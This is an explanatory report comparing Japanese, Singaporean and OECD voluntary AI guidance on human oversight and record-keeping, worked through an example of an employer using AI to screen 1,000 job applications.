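# Human Oversight and Decision Records in Voluntary AI Guidance for Business

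## What the guidance covers and the terms it uses

Voluntary AI guidance for business is a government body's recommendations on how companies should build, sell or use artificial intelligence, with no penalty of its own attached. Lawyers call this soft law. In Japan, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issue it jointly. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) and Australia's government have also published guidance, and the best-known example in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Much of this guidance covers when a person should take part in a decision that an AI system has helped to make, and what records would let somebody else reconstruct that decision later.

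Governments have deliberately chosen voluntary guidance. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) explains that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. Existing law still applies, so a company that adopts PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) must obey the same statutes as before, including the rules of its own sector.

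### From the principles of 2019 to working instructions

Current guidance owes much to statements of principle from 2019, which were far more general. Japan adopted its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March of that year, based on work by an expert body, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI. The document has three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles. The council wrote that people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use" AI. This principle concerns the use of AI in general and doesn't specify who decides an individual case. The council also asked for explanations appropriate to the situation, such as when AI is in use and how the operator obtained the data.

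Two months later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" and for traceability, meaning the ability to follow a decision back to its data, model version and responsible people, and forward to its effects. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to honour, but it is not legally binding.

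When the OECD revised the text in May 2024, it replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The new version also provides for people to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD moved traceability from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. The stated purpose of traceability, to allow analysis of a system's outputs and answers to inquiries, hardly changed, but it is now in the same principle as the duty to answer for what a system does.

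The two sets of principles from 2019 do not specify which job applications a recruiter has to look at or how long an employer should keep the files. Operational guidance is meant to supply such details, though it did not always come after the principles. PDPC released the first edition of its framework in January 2019, before either set, to turn ethical ideas into steps that organisations could readily adopt. In Japan, MIC followed the Social Principles with its *AI Utilization Guidelines* later in 2019, and in April 2024 the two ministries merged that text with two others into the AI Guidelines for Business. The newest guidance covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, often through other software. Singapore launched a framework for them on 22 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework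 for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Why a company would follow a text without penalties

MIC and METI appeal first to reputation. They warn that a company may lose business opportunities and find it hard to maintain its value if society judges its efforts inappropriate or insufficient. They give no evidence of how often this happens.

Contracts and procurement can turn voluntary recommendations into obligations. The Japanese ministries ask businesses to settle among themselves, by contract or public commitment, who is responsible for what. If a supply contract includes a recommended practice, a supplier that ignores it is in breach. The Japanese government's May 2025 guideline on buying and using generative AI draws on the AI Guidelines for Business, so ministry tenders may include content from them.

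In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published framework is an obvious benchmark for the defendant's conduct. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions to see how much weight such standards carry. Following a standard was almost never conclusive, and departing from one was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts mostly admitted standards as evidence and debated whether they fitted the case. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI frameworks to enter litigation the same way, and they list "human-in-the-loop" procedures among the operational standards most likely to appear in negligence claims.

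Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* goes further and describes frameworks such as NIST's as turning into de facto legal requirements. The case law it cites supports a weaker conclusion. One ruling it quotes, from a federal court in Florida, holds that advisory guidelines are admissible on the standard of care "while not conclusive". Hurwitz and Lu's reading seems safer, though their sample is fairly small and many of its cases concern ladders, vehicles and industrial machinery. American courts have had few chances to rule on AI frameworks in particular.

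A company's own written policies can also count against it. Hurwitz and Lu note that departing from one's own safety practice can serve as evidence of negligence when it increases the risk. If a hospital's policy promises that a doctor confirms every AI diagnosis, and its doctors do not, a claimant can use that policy to help show negligence. The guidance therefore gives companies a reason to adopt procedures, but only those they will carry out.

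### Consequential decisions and degrees of human involvement

The guidance covers human oversight of consequential decisions, those that materially affect a person's rights, money, work, health or access to services, such as refusing a loan. None of it proposes that a person should check everything an AI system does, such as choosing which shoes to show a shopper. The official texts describe roughly the same group of decisions in different words. MIC and METI single out the use of AI output in "an evaluation of a specific individual or group", while PDPC considers the probability and severity of harm to the person the decision is about.

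For such decisions, the texts call for human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does. The term can describe a doctor who weighs each diagnosis or an engineer who glances at a dashboard once a day. PDPC therefore distinguishes three degrees of oversight, and its terms for them are now widely used.

With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing takes effect until a person acts. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and then makes the final decision. PDPC adds that the AI has to supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and the weight of each, a condition that people who use the phrase often leave out.

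With a human over the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can step in when something goes wrong. PDPC illustrates this with a driver who changes the settings of a navigation system during a trip. The example is imperfect because the driver also picks the route at the start, which looks more like a human in the loop. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without anyone involved in the individual case, as when an online shop recommends products.

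Whether a business acts directly on an AI's judgement or uses it only as support can matter for liability as well as for good practice. METI reports that businesses hesitate to adopt AI because the law on liability is unclear, and it convened a study group on the subject. *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (EU-Japan Centre, 2025) describes one of the group's cases, in which an AI inspection service ran without trouble until the fourth year, when it missed a cutter blade among the products and a consumer was injured. The group asked whether the developer of such a system might owe a higher duty of care when a business acts directly on the AI's judgement than when the AI is only a support tool.

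### A thousand job applications

The three degrees are less clear-cut when applied to an ordinary business process. For example, an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. An AI system scores all of them, a recruiter reads the 50 with the highest scores, and the software automatically rejects the other 950. In the guidance, the employer is the "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system in its business. Japan's term is "AI business user".

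Under PDPC's definition, no human is in the loop for the 950 rejections, because each takes effect without any action by a person. The recruiter is in the loop only for the other 50 decisions. The system therefore has two degrees of human involvement, and a company that describes it as "human-in-the-loop" is correct for only one in twenty of its decisions.

An employer who chooses to read 50 applications decides how many people the software will reject, but the score determines which ones. Saying that somebody watches the process would therefore be a better defence than saying that a person chose the cut-off. The 950 rejected applicants have a human over the loop if a manager inspects the scores before the rejections go out and has the authority and time to halt them. A monthly summary that reaches the manager after the rejections have gone out is not enough.

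PDPC's definition is harder to apply when a recruiter sees a list of 950 names and presses "reject all". The click is an affirmative human act, so it meets the first half of the definition, but it fails the other half because nobody could make 950 informed decisions with one click. Reading the applications at three minutes each would take 47.5 hours, which the employer presumably bought the system to avoid.

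Reviewing only the top 50 also limits which mistakes the recruiter can catch. The recruiter will probably notice a weak candidate whom the AI scored too highly, but no one will read a strong candidate's application if a low score puts it among the other 950. The review therefore protects the employer against poor hires but does nothing for applicants whom the system wrongly rejects.

### Three kinds of record

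Suppose applicant 612, one of the 950, asks what happened. The employer's answer depends on which records it kept. An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, produced and did. A decision record covers one decision, including the AI output, who reviewed it, what they decided and why. System documentation describes the system as a whole, including its purpose, design, data, tests and owner.

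| Record | Contents in the hiring example | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Application received, score, model version, time of the rejection message | That the system gave applicant 612 a score of 41 and sent a rejection two seconds later | That the score was sound, or what any person thought about it |
| Decision record | Score, recruiter's name, outcome, reason, date | Who took responsibility for a decision and what reason they gave | That the stated reason was the real one, or that the recruiter would have decided the same without seeing the score |
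| System documentation | Intended use, training data, test results, responsible manager | What the employer knew about the system before using it | How the system treated any one applicant |

For applicant 612, the employer can produce a log entry and a description of the system, but not a complete decision record, because no one reviewed the application. An accurate record would leave the reviewer's name blank. A template that filled in "HR department" for all 950 would hide the lack of review, which an investigator needs to know about.

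MIC and METI address all of this in general terms. They ask businesses to keep logs, including inputs, outputs and the rationale of the AI's decisions, as far as the volume and content of the data allow. They say a business should consider how important the logs are for finding the causes of accidents, preventing new ones and proving liability for damage when it decides how often to log and how long to keep the logs. They also ask the AI provider, the company that supplies the system, to document the system's architecture and the data processing that influences decisions. An employer that buys its scoring software will usually depend on the supplier for this documentation.

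Oversight and records depend on each other. A careful review and a careless one look the same from outside, because in both cases the recruiter opens the file and an outcome follows. Only a record can help tell them apart, and then imperfectly. If the log shows that the recruiter had each application open for six seconds, the recruiter is unlikely to have read them seriously. If the decision records show that the recruiter agreed with the AI's ranking in every one of several hundred cases, the ranking may be excellent, or the recruiter may be showing automation bias, a tendency, studied in experiments, to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Agreement rates alone cannot settle which it is. The employer would need more evidence, such as the judgments of a second recruiter who reviews a sample of applications without seeing the scores.

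Human oversight also depends on records. A reviewer who sees only the score of 41 must either accept it or guess. To disagree on good grounds, the recruiter needs the application, the factors behind the score and some idea of where the system tends to go wrong, which means drawing on the log and the system documentation. Later reviews need records too. If the employer deletes the 950 applications on the day it rejects them, it can never find out how many good candidates it lost, and it has little to offer a regulator who asks. PDPC similarly argues that documenting how an organisation assessed its risks and chose its level of human involvement helps it respond to challenges from individuals, other businesses and regulators.

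### Four questions for every framework

The official texts differ in length, structure and vocabulary, and the same phrase can refer to different demands in different texts. Answering the same four questions about one employer under each text makes them comparable.

1. Which decisions call for a person? A rule that covers only final hiring decisions would be satisfied by the recruiter's work on the 50. A rule that covers every evaluation of an individual would reach the 950 as well.
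2. What must that person be able to do? The recruiter might have the power to change a single outcome, to see why the system produced a score, or to stop the whole run. Time and training belong here too, since a power that nobody has the hours to use protects no one.
3. What must the company record? A demand for logs leaves the recruiter's reasons out, and a demand for documentation of the system may leave out applicant 612 altogether.
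4. How long must the company keep the records, and who may see them? If applicant 612 complains after eight months and the employer deleted its logs after six, the quality of those logs no longer matters. Nor does it help the applicant much if only the employer and its supplier can read them.

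## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

MIC and METI have revised the AI Guidelines for Business twice since April 2024, publishing version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. They describe the text as "non-binding soft law" and expect to keep revising it. The main part sets out principles, and a much longer appendix suggests how to carry them out. The English version of the main part is a provisional translation, so small differences in its wording shouldn't carry too much weight.

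The ministries assign duties to three roles: the AI provider, the AI business user, and the AI developer, which builds and trains models. Ten common principles, C-1 to C-10, apply to all three. Additional points that apply to only one role have the prefix D, P or U. For example, U-7 i is the first additional point for business users under principle 7.

A company can have more than one role. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), the Japanese appendix with the changes from version 1.1 marked, gives as its first example of an AI system a hiring tool that a company builds for itself. One department trains a model on past application forms and their pass-or-fail results, two other departments provide the tool, and recruiters across the group use its output as reference information when they screen applicants. The company is therefore the developer, provider and business user. The employer with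 1,000 applications is only a business user because it bought its software, and its supplier is the provider.

Who holds the logs depends on whether the employer acquired the AI system or subscribes to it as a service. According to the appendix, a business user that acquires a system operates it as its own asset, while the provider operates the system behind a subscription service. If the employer subscribes, the record of applicant 612's score is probably on the provider's computers.

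### When a person should take part

Under the safety heading in C-2, businesses should ensure "controllability", meaning that people can control the AI when necessary and monitor it periodically and objectively. The amount of control depends on the system's purpose and on the severity and likelihood of a violation of people's rights. This clause concerns the system as a whole, so a manager who can suspend the scoring software and occasionally checks its results could satisfy it without reading any individual applications.

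The appendix suggests ways for developers to make such control possible, including a kill switch, a return to an earlier version and a "fallback" design. In a fallback design, the system switches to fixed rules or leaves the final decision to a person when something goes wrong. Leaving the decision to a person works only if someone is available, and an employer that bought software so its staff wouldn't have to read 1,000 applications may have no one free to read them.

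C-3 deals with fairness and comes closer to addressing individual decisions. To prevent unfair results, businesses should "consider" timely human intervention so that the AI does not decide alone. An employer that considers intervention and decides against it has still followed this guidance. The wording is firmer, at least in English, for cases where people do intervene. MIC and METI call it "essential" to keep automation bias from influencing their judgement.

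A footnote lists two measures against that bias. People should be trained in the characteristics and limits of AI, and anyone who approves an AI evaluation should first consider the grounds for approval independently. A recruiter who sees a score of 88 and then looks for signs of a strong candidate has not considered the grounds independently. The employer could hide the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression, though the ministries do not specify a method.

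The appendix gives more help on when to involve a person. It lists cases where statistics predict the future poorly, where a decision seriously affects someone and so needs a convincing reason, and where social bias in the training data could lead to discrimination. Hiring can involve all of these. The appendix describes an IT company whose recruitment system learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, to prefer male applicants. The company tried to correct the bias but abandoned the system because it expected other forms of discrimination to follow. The list is in the chapter for AI developers, which an employer that only buys software has little reason to read.

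The clause that matters most for applicants is U-7 i. It applies when a business intends to use AI output as a reference for evaluating a specific individual or group. The business should then:

- tell the people concerned that it is using AI;
- follow the recommended procedures for accuracy, fairness and transparency;
- have people make a reasonable judgement that takes automation bias into account;
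- give an explanation if the person asks for one.

One case in the appendix shows why notice matters. A recruitment service used AI to predict which candidates would drop out or turn down an offer, and supplied these predictions to others. Its explanations to job-seekers were unclear, and for a time its terms did not require their consent to share their data. The service closed after criticism of how it used personal information.

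U-7 i is better read as expecting a human judgement in every evaluation of a person, so fully automatic rejection departs from it. The words "as a reference" assume that the AI only informs a person's decision, but when software rejects 950 applicants by itself, the output is the decision. Read literally, the clause would protect an applicant whom a recruiter rejects with the help of a score, but not one whose application nobody opens, which can hardly be the intention.

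The appendix gives hiring as an example of excessive dependence on AI. It covers employers that adopt the AI's judgement unchanged and employers whose staff make the final decision but trust the AI too much to check its judgement. In either case the business may face criticism and demands to account for the decision, so an employer gains little by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

MIC's minutes, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), record a joint meeting on 12 March at which two expert groups discussed the draft. Kozuka, one of the members, complained that the part for business users contains comparatively little, although more and more companies without AI expertise will depend on it. A ministry official agreed that information for users was missing in some places and vague in others.

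### What to record

C-6 recommends keeping logs of a model's training, its inference and the rationale for its decisions. Inference is the step in which a trained model receives new data, such as applicant 612's application, and computes an output, such as the score of 41. The employer will rarely have the training logs, which the developer creates long before the first application arrives.

C-7 adds traceability in both directions. An investigator could start from the rejection of applicant 612 and trace backward to the score, the model version, the origin of the training data and the manager who set the cut-off. If the supplier discovers that one version of its model misreads a common file format, the employer needs to trace forward from that fault to every applicant the version scored, which is possible only if each log entry includes the version number.

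One of the imaginary companies in the appendix worries that it will be unable to check an AI decision afterwards because it did not save the model's version, and it responds by storing the training data. It should save the model as well, because training again on the same data does not necessarily reproduce the model that made the decision.

The tracing clause also covers "decisions" made while a business uses an AI system, a term broad enough to include a recruiter's decision. This is the closest the main text comes to recommending a decision record. But MIC and METI do not list what such a record should contain, such as the reviewer's name or reasons. An employer could trace every step of the software without learning why the recruiter rejected an applicant.

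C-7 asks each business to name a person responsible for its accountability, which the ministries define as taking actual and legal responsibility for AI and creating the conditions for doing so. The business names this person for the organisation as a whole rather than for each decision. If the employer appoints its head of personnel, applicant 612 knows whom to write to but not who, if anyone, read the application.

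Businesses should keep this documentation "for a prescribed period" and have it available when needed. They can use any suitable tool and don't need to keep it on paper. The main text does not specify the length of the period, and C-6 likewise leaves log retention to each business.

The additional points divide the work as follows:

| Role | Oversight | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design ways to limit harm when the system misbehaves (D-2 ii) | Work records for later verification (D-6 i); documents on the development process, data collection, labelling and algorithms (D-7 ii) |
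| Provider | Check periodically that customers use the system for proper purposes (P-2 ii); monitor outputs and rationales for bias (P-3 i) | Documents on the system's architecture and the data processing that influences decisions (P-6 i) |
| Business user | Understand the accuracy and risks of an output before using it (U-2 i); notice, human judgement and explanation when evaluating people (U-7 i) | Store and use the provider's documents (U-7 ii) |

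The business user has to judge people fairly and explain the result, but it is the developer and the provider who know how the system works. Developers should, as far as possible, write their documents so that third parties can check them, but MIC and METI add that developers need not disclose all of these documents. The business user's duty to record its own decisions is not among the additional points. It follows only from the common principles, which an employer might overlook if it read only the part for its own role.

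An employer should therefore settle access to records before it signs a contract. In another imaginary case in the appendix, a company whose staff can't read the code asks its developer to automatically log the inputs and outputs that most affect performance, and to teach the staff how to monitor them. This is sensible, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. A small employer that buys a standard product may have to accept whatever logs come with it.

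### What the qualifiers leave to the company

Most clauses on records are qualified. The duty of traceability applies only "to the extent that is reasonable and technically possible", so it ends where either condition fails. A complete account of why a large model produced a certain score may be technically impossible. Saving every intermediate calculation may be possible but unreasonable, because the effort could be out of proportion to the benefit.

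The employer could hardly use either test to justify not keeping basic records. If each application takes up 200 kilobytes, all 1,000 take up 200 megabytes. The scores, times and version numbers add almost nothing, so all the records would fit on an ordinary phone.

Logging has a different limit, "to the extent possible based on the data amount or contents". A shop may have too much camera footage to keep all of it. The contents matter for job applications, which contain personal data, so the employer must also comply with Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information. The employer can reasonably argue for deleting applications after some time, but would find it harder to defend deleting them on the day of rejection, before applicant 612 has had a chance to ask a question.

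U-7 i places no such limit on notice, human judgement or explanation. The phrase "at the reasonable level" applies only to the help desk for enquiries. This clause protects applicants most and is one of the least qualified, although "reasonable judgment" is open to interpretation. MIC and METI do not say, for example, whether six seconds spent on an application is enough for a recruiter to make a reasonable judgment.

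The appendix gives companies even more freedom. MIC considers the general "behavioural goals" important for every business whose AI poses a certain risk to society, but leaves each business to choose among the practical suggestions under them. Companies can also pick only the items they need from the worksheet for planning specific measures, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026).

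In some places the ministries ask for a public explanation in return. A company that sets no AI governance goals because it considers its risks slight should publish that decision and the reason, and a company that decides not to disclose its governance practices should do the same. An employer that set no goals on these grounds would have to state publicly that rejecting 950 people without reading their applications poses little risk, which few would want to do.

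MIC and METI justify this freedom by arguing that excessive precautions might inhibit the use of AI or reduce its benefits, so the effort should match the risk. This is reasonable for a low-risk system, such as one that recommends shoes. But an applicant learns very little from a company's statement that it follows the Guidelines. One employer might keep complete records for five years and another only scores for 30 days, and both could claim to have done what was reasonable.

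### Additions for AI agents

Version 1.2 adds AI agents to the definitions in the main part. One example in the appendix is an airline's agent that suggests a destination, checks for free seats and books the flight. Such an agent can do damage that a system limited to recommendations cannot. According to the appendix, agents may order goods or delete files without anyone intending it.

*AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (MIC and METI, 2026), a set of slides summarising the draft changes for the March meeting, divides the new precautions among developers, providers and business users. It is important for providers to build a mechanism that brings in human judgement, set suitable permissions and restrict the tools and systems an agent can connect to. It is important for business users to use that mechanism when an output could have serious effects or cause damage, and to check and report on the agent's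 operation history regularly. The slides also warn developers about the reasons that language models generate for their decisions.

Suppose the employer replaces its scoring software with an agent that also writes to applicants and arranges interviews. The provider could build in a checkpoint, so that the agent can draft 950 rejections but cannot send them until a recruiter approves them. The employer would then have to give the recruiter enough time to examine them. If the product has no checkpoint, the employer may be unable to add one.

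An operation history is a log of the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent. By checking it regularly, an employer can discover that the agent has been rejecting everyone who applied from abroad, correct the fault, and write to those applicants again. Because the check happens after the agent has acted, it cannot stop the first wrong message, so it complements an approval checkpoint but does not replace it. Permissions can prevent some harm in advance, for example by not letting the agent delete applications.

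In a footnote in the appendix, the ministries say that, as agents become more autonomous, human monitoring alone may well be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems. They suggest studying other safeguards, such as AI systems that monitor each other.

### What a model's stated reasons can prove

The warning to developers affects how companies should read C-6, which calls for businesses to log the "rationales" of AI decisions. As the ministries' slides summarise it, explainability is important for auditing an agent's autonomous decisions, but the reasons a large language model gives are merely plausible output and do not explain its internal decision logic, even though they are the easiest rationales for a business to collect.

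The usefulness of a logged rationale depends on the type of system. To illustrate what a model is, MIC and METI cite a standard that uses the equation y = 3 + 7x. If x is 2, the result is 17, of which 14 comes from the input and 3 is constant. A log with these numbers explains the calculation completely. A log can explain a hiring score that adds up points just as fully. If an applicant received 20 points for qualifications, 15 for experience and 6 for a test, the log shows how the system arrived at 41.

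A language model that scores the same application may explain a low score by writing that the applicant has never led a team. It generates this explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation may be accurate, or the score may have depended on something else, such as the layout of the résumé. The log proves that the model produced the explanation at a certain time, but not that the lack of leadership experience caused the low score.

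If the employer sends the sentence to applicant 612 as the explanation under U-7 i, the employer may be giving a false reason in good faith. If the recruiter copies it into the decision record, the record attributes to the recruiter a reason that no person thought of. A fluent explanation might also make the recruiter less inclined to follow the footnote on automation bias and consider the grounds independently.

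Companies should still keep the stated reasons, but label them as model output. If the output lists a career break to raise children as a reason for marking down an applicant, it gives an investigator a useful lead, whether or not the break determined the score.

Testing the system gives better evidence, but the employer can do this only if it has kept the application, the instructions to the model, and a record of the model version and settings, and if the supplier has kept the old model available. The employer could then add two years of team leadership to the application and have the model score it again. The appendix notes that the same system can reach different judgements on different occasions because models are probabilistic, so a single repetition would prove little. The employer might score each version of the application 20 times and compare the averages. If the edited version's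 average stays near 41, the stated reason is doubtful. If it rises to 60, leadership experience does affect the score, although other factors may have mattered too.

Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a company's documents before answering. MIC and METI expect this to make the basis of an output more transparent. A log of the search provides more than the model's own account because it records which documents the model received, but it doesn't show how much each one influenced the output.

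### The claim that a human in the loop is now mandatory

The Japanese documents do not support some commentators' reports that version 1.2 made a human in the loop mandatory. Those commentators also disagree on how the appendix treats human review. The slides describe human-judgement mechanisms and checks of operation histories as 重要 ("important"). For business users, they link human judgement to outputs that could have serious effects or cause damage, so the recommendation does not cover everything an agent does. The introduction to the redlined appendix says that businesses need not carry out all of it as written, and the chapter for developers describes its specific methods only as examples.

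The title of behavioural goal 3-1 in the appendix uses 必須化, a Japanese word for making something compulsory. The goal concerns a company's internal procedures. Management should include a step that compares each AI project with the company's own AI goals and has the team reconsider if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Someone who does not work on the project should take part. Despite the title, the ministries write only that they expect businesses to do this, and the goal does not require a person to review individual AI decisions.

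The discussion of the draft also suggests that human-in-the-loop was not compulsory. According to the minutes, the chair, Sudo, said that the place of human-in-the-loop as AI advances would be an important question for the following years. Sudo is unlikely to have said this if the draft had already required it. The footnote on the limits of human monitoring would also be strange in a text that required a person to approve every action.

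The slides' phrase "mechanism that brings in human judgement" is broader than "human in the loop" and could also cover a human over the loop. An agent that waits for approval before it sends 950 rejections has a human in the loop for that step. If the agent sends them one by one while a manager watches and can interrupt it, the manager is over the loop.

Version 1.2 of the guidelines pays more attention to human judgement, especially for AI agents, as commentators have noted. The guidelines are voluntary, but a contract can make the recommendation on human judgement binding on a particular company.

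### The AI Promotion Act and negligence

Japan's AI statute, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (AI Promotion Act), came into full effect in September 2025 but did not turn the Guidelines into law. Article 13 of the Act provides for a separate government guideline, which the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. MIC and METI describe its purpose as encouraging "voluntary and proactive efforts" by everyone involved in AI. Companies in Japan therefore have both the guideline under the Act and the more detailed AI Guidelines for Business, and both rely on voluntary action.

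The Act may nevertheless give the Guidelines more influence. At the March meeting, a senior MIC official said that the Guidelines now had a place in relation to the Act and that their weight as rules was growing. Hirano, who chairs one of the two expert groups, went further, citing Article 7. According to the minutes, businesses that use AI "must cooperate" under that article, whereas citizens and research institutions need only endeavour to do so. The government has told parliament that the article creates only a duty to make an effort, but Hirano considers the wording for businesses clearly stronger. Even on Hirano's reading, a duty to cooperate is much less demanding than a duty to have a person review each AI decision.

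The Guidelines provide no safe harbour, meaning a rule that would protect a company from some liability because it had followed them. Neither the main text nor the minutes contain a statement by the ministries, MIC and METI, that following the Guidelines protects a company in court. The ministries say only that logs can help to prove the conditions for liability, which could help either side.

Members of the expert groups were more willing to take a position. Kozuka argued that negligence depends on the steps a developer took, and that a developer who took steps society recognises as proper should not count as negligent. In Kozuka's view, the Guidelines describe such steps in the part for developers and, to some extent, in the part for providers. Hirano added that the Civil Code does not define negligence and that courts have judged it by the general rules of society. The steps in the Guidelines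 could become such rules. The minutes do not present these opinions as ministry policy.

Kozuka's argument is plausible, but if the Guidelines become the ordinary standard of care, a company that ignores them will have more difficulty defending itself. The qualifiers would then matter in court, because a claimant would have to show what was "reasonable and technically possible" for that company at the time. The argument also doesn't help the employer much, since it concerns developers and, in part, providers. The employer is a business user, for whom the Guidelines are least detailed.

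When the groups met, METI had recently published for comment a draft guide to civil liability in the use of AI. According to the minutes, the ministries planned to consider how to reflect the final version in the Guidelines and to watch for court decisions. Hirano noted that there was little case law so far and that lawyers would have to argue by analogy.

### The thousand applications under Japan's text

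Under U-7 i, the employer with 1,000 applications should use human judgement in evaluating people, and on the better reading this includes the 950 applicants whom the software rejects as well as the 50 whose applications the recruiter reads. The recruiter should be trained in the limits of AI and able to consider the grounds independently of the score, and someone should be able to control the system as a whole, but the ministries set no minimum time for reading an application. The employer should log inputs, outputs and rationales as far as possible, make decisions traceable, name a responsible person and keep the supplier's documents, although the Guidelines do not specifically call for the recruiter's reasons. The employer chooses the retention period. Applicant 612 should learn that the employer uses AI and receive an explanation on request, and MIC and METI consider it desirable to respond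 appropriately when people disadvantaged by an AI evaluation ask for information. The Guidelines provide no penalty if the employer refuses, and the applicant would then need another law or a court order to see the logs.

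## Singapore's frameworks for AI decisions and AI agents

Japan's ministries expect human judgement when a business evaluates people, but they give no procedure for working out how much human judgement other decisions need. Singapore's PDPC offers one in the second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework, published in January 2020. Singapore's newer guidance on AI agents builds on that framework.

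PDPC wrote the framework for organisations that deploy AI at scale, not for those that only update commercial software that now includes an AI feature. The framework therefore covers an employer that buys a system to score 1,000 applications. It arguably doesn't cover an employer whose existing personnel software starts scoring applicants after an update, even though those applicants face the same kind of scoring.

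### How a company chooses the degree of involvement

The procedure starts with the company's reasons for using AI and ends with a human in, over or out of the loop:

1. The company decides what it wants from the system, such as consistency or lower costs, and weighs that against the risks in the light of its corporate values.
2. It defines harm for its own business. A hospital considers the harm of a wrong diagnosis, a clothing shop that of a wrong recommendation.
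3. It rates the probability and the severity of harm to the individual or organisation that the decision is about, which gives one of four combinations of high and low.
4. It considers other factors, which PDPC lists in a footnote: whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it or obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible or meaningful for a person to take part.
5. It chooses a degree of involvement, documents the assessment and reviews it periodically.

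PDPC's worked example is an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. A poor recommendation does little harm because customers still decide what to buy. The probability of a poor recommendation may be high or low, depending on how good the system is. PDPC chooses a human-out-of-the-loop approach in both cases, so the choice in this example depends only on the severity of harm.

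Real companies gave other reasons for their choice of human oversight. Grab, a ride-hailing company, uses AI to match drivers with passengers and makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. It chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach because nobody could review that many in time and a poor match seldom endangers anyone's life. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks with regulatory reporting, kept a human in the loop because interpreting its results takes legal or policy knowledge and a wrong recommendation could put a bank in breach of the rules. Suade chose a human-over-the-loop approach for tuning the model because some customers prefer false alarms to missed cases and others prefer the reverse.

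These two cases are in the framework. A separate compendium of company cases, published at the same time, includes DBS Bank's AI model for detecting money laundering. According to Computer Weekly, DBS considered the probability and severity of harm and chose a human over the loop, so that the model could freely make decisions about transactions. Money laundering can do serious harm, so DBS evidently did not think high severity required a human in the loop.

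### Harm that is rare but severe

DBS could read the method that way because PDPC assigns a degree of human involvement only to low severity, in the shop example, and does not say which degree applies to either high-severity combination. PDPC's plain-language summary, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), gives even less guidance, because it relates human involvement to "severity and probability of harm" together.

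PDPC does not ask companies to multiply the probability of harm by its severity, and its footnote on reversibility is a good reason not to. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 loss, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1 in both cases, but a company can easily refund $10, while the larger loss may ruin somebody.

PDPC gives more definite advice for safety-critical systems. It considers it prudent to let a person take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to have the system shut down safely where human control is impossible. That means at least a human over the loop, and it is the closest PDPC comes to saying how to handle rare catastrophes. The advice does not apply to decisions about loans or jobs, because they are not safety-critical.

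Whether a harm seems rare also depends on whether the company looks at the error rate or the number of errors. At 5,000 allocations a minute, Grab makes 7.2 million a day, so a fault affecting one in a million would occur about seven times a day. If 2% of the employer's 950 automatic rejections are wrong, the employer may call that a low probability, but 19 people would be wrongly rejected in a single round of hiring.

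PDPC adds that some risks appear only at the group level, as when many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm and make the market more volatile. Similarly, if many employers buy the same scoring software, an error in how it scores applicant 612's career will recur at each of them, and an employer that considers only its own vacancy will underestimate the harm.

### A company that rates its own risks

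The company that wants to use the system also defines the harm, estimates its probability and decides how severe it is. The employer could reason that rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, call the severity low and reach the same conclusion as the shop. The comparison fails because applicant 612 cannot ignore a rejection the way a customer can ignore a recommendation.

A business could also judge feasibility in whatever way suits it. PDPC's examples of cases where human involvement is unfeasible are high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, in which a person would be too slow to take part. Reading the 950 applications would be expensive but possible, so the employer can't honestly call it unfeasible.

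PDPC relies mostly on documentation to keep companies honest about their ratings. If a company uses AI in a way that departs from its own values, it should do so consciously and record why. An employer that has to record the loss of a job opportunity as "low severity" may reconsider the rating, but it can keep the assessment in its files, where no applicant will see it.

PDPC's advice on communication is more useful to applicants. Where a fully automatic decision may have a material effect on a consumer, PDPC considers it reasonable to offer a review by a human. The advice is mainly about consumers, though it refers to "individuals" when it suggests a channel for such requests. But a review on request covers only the people who ask for one. If 5% of the 950 ask, the recruiter reads about 48 more applications, and any mistakes in the other 902 remain.

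### Audit trails and other records

PDPC considers a model traceable if the company documents the model's decisions, and the data and processes behind them, in a way that is easy to understand. It suggests an audit trail that covers the model's training and the "AI-augmented decision". It also suggests a "black box recorder" that captures all input data, and storage that protects the records from alteration for periods relevant to the industry.

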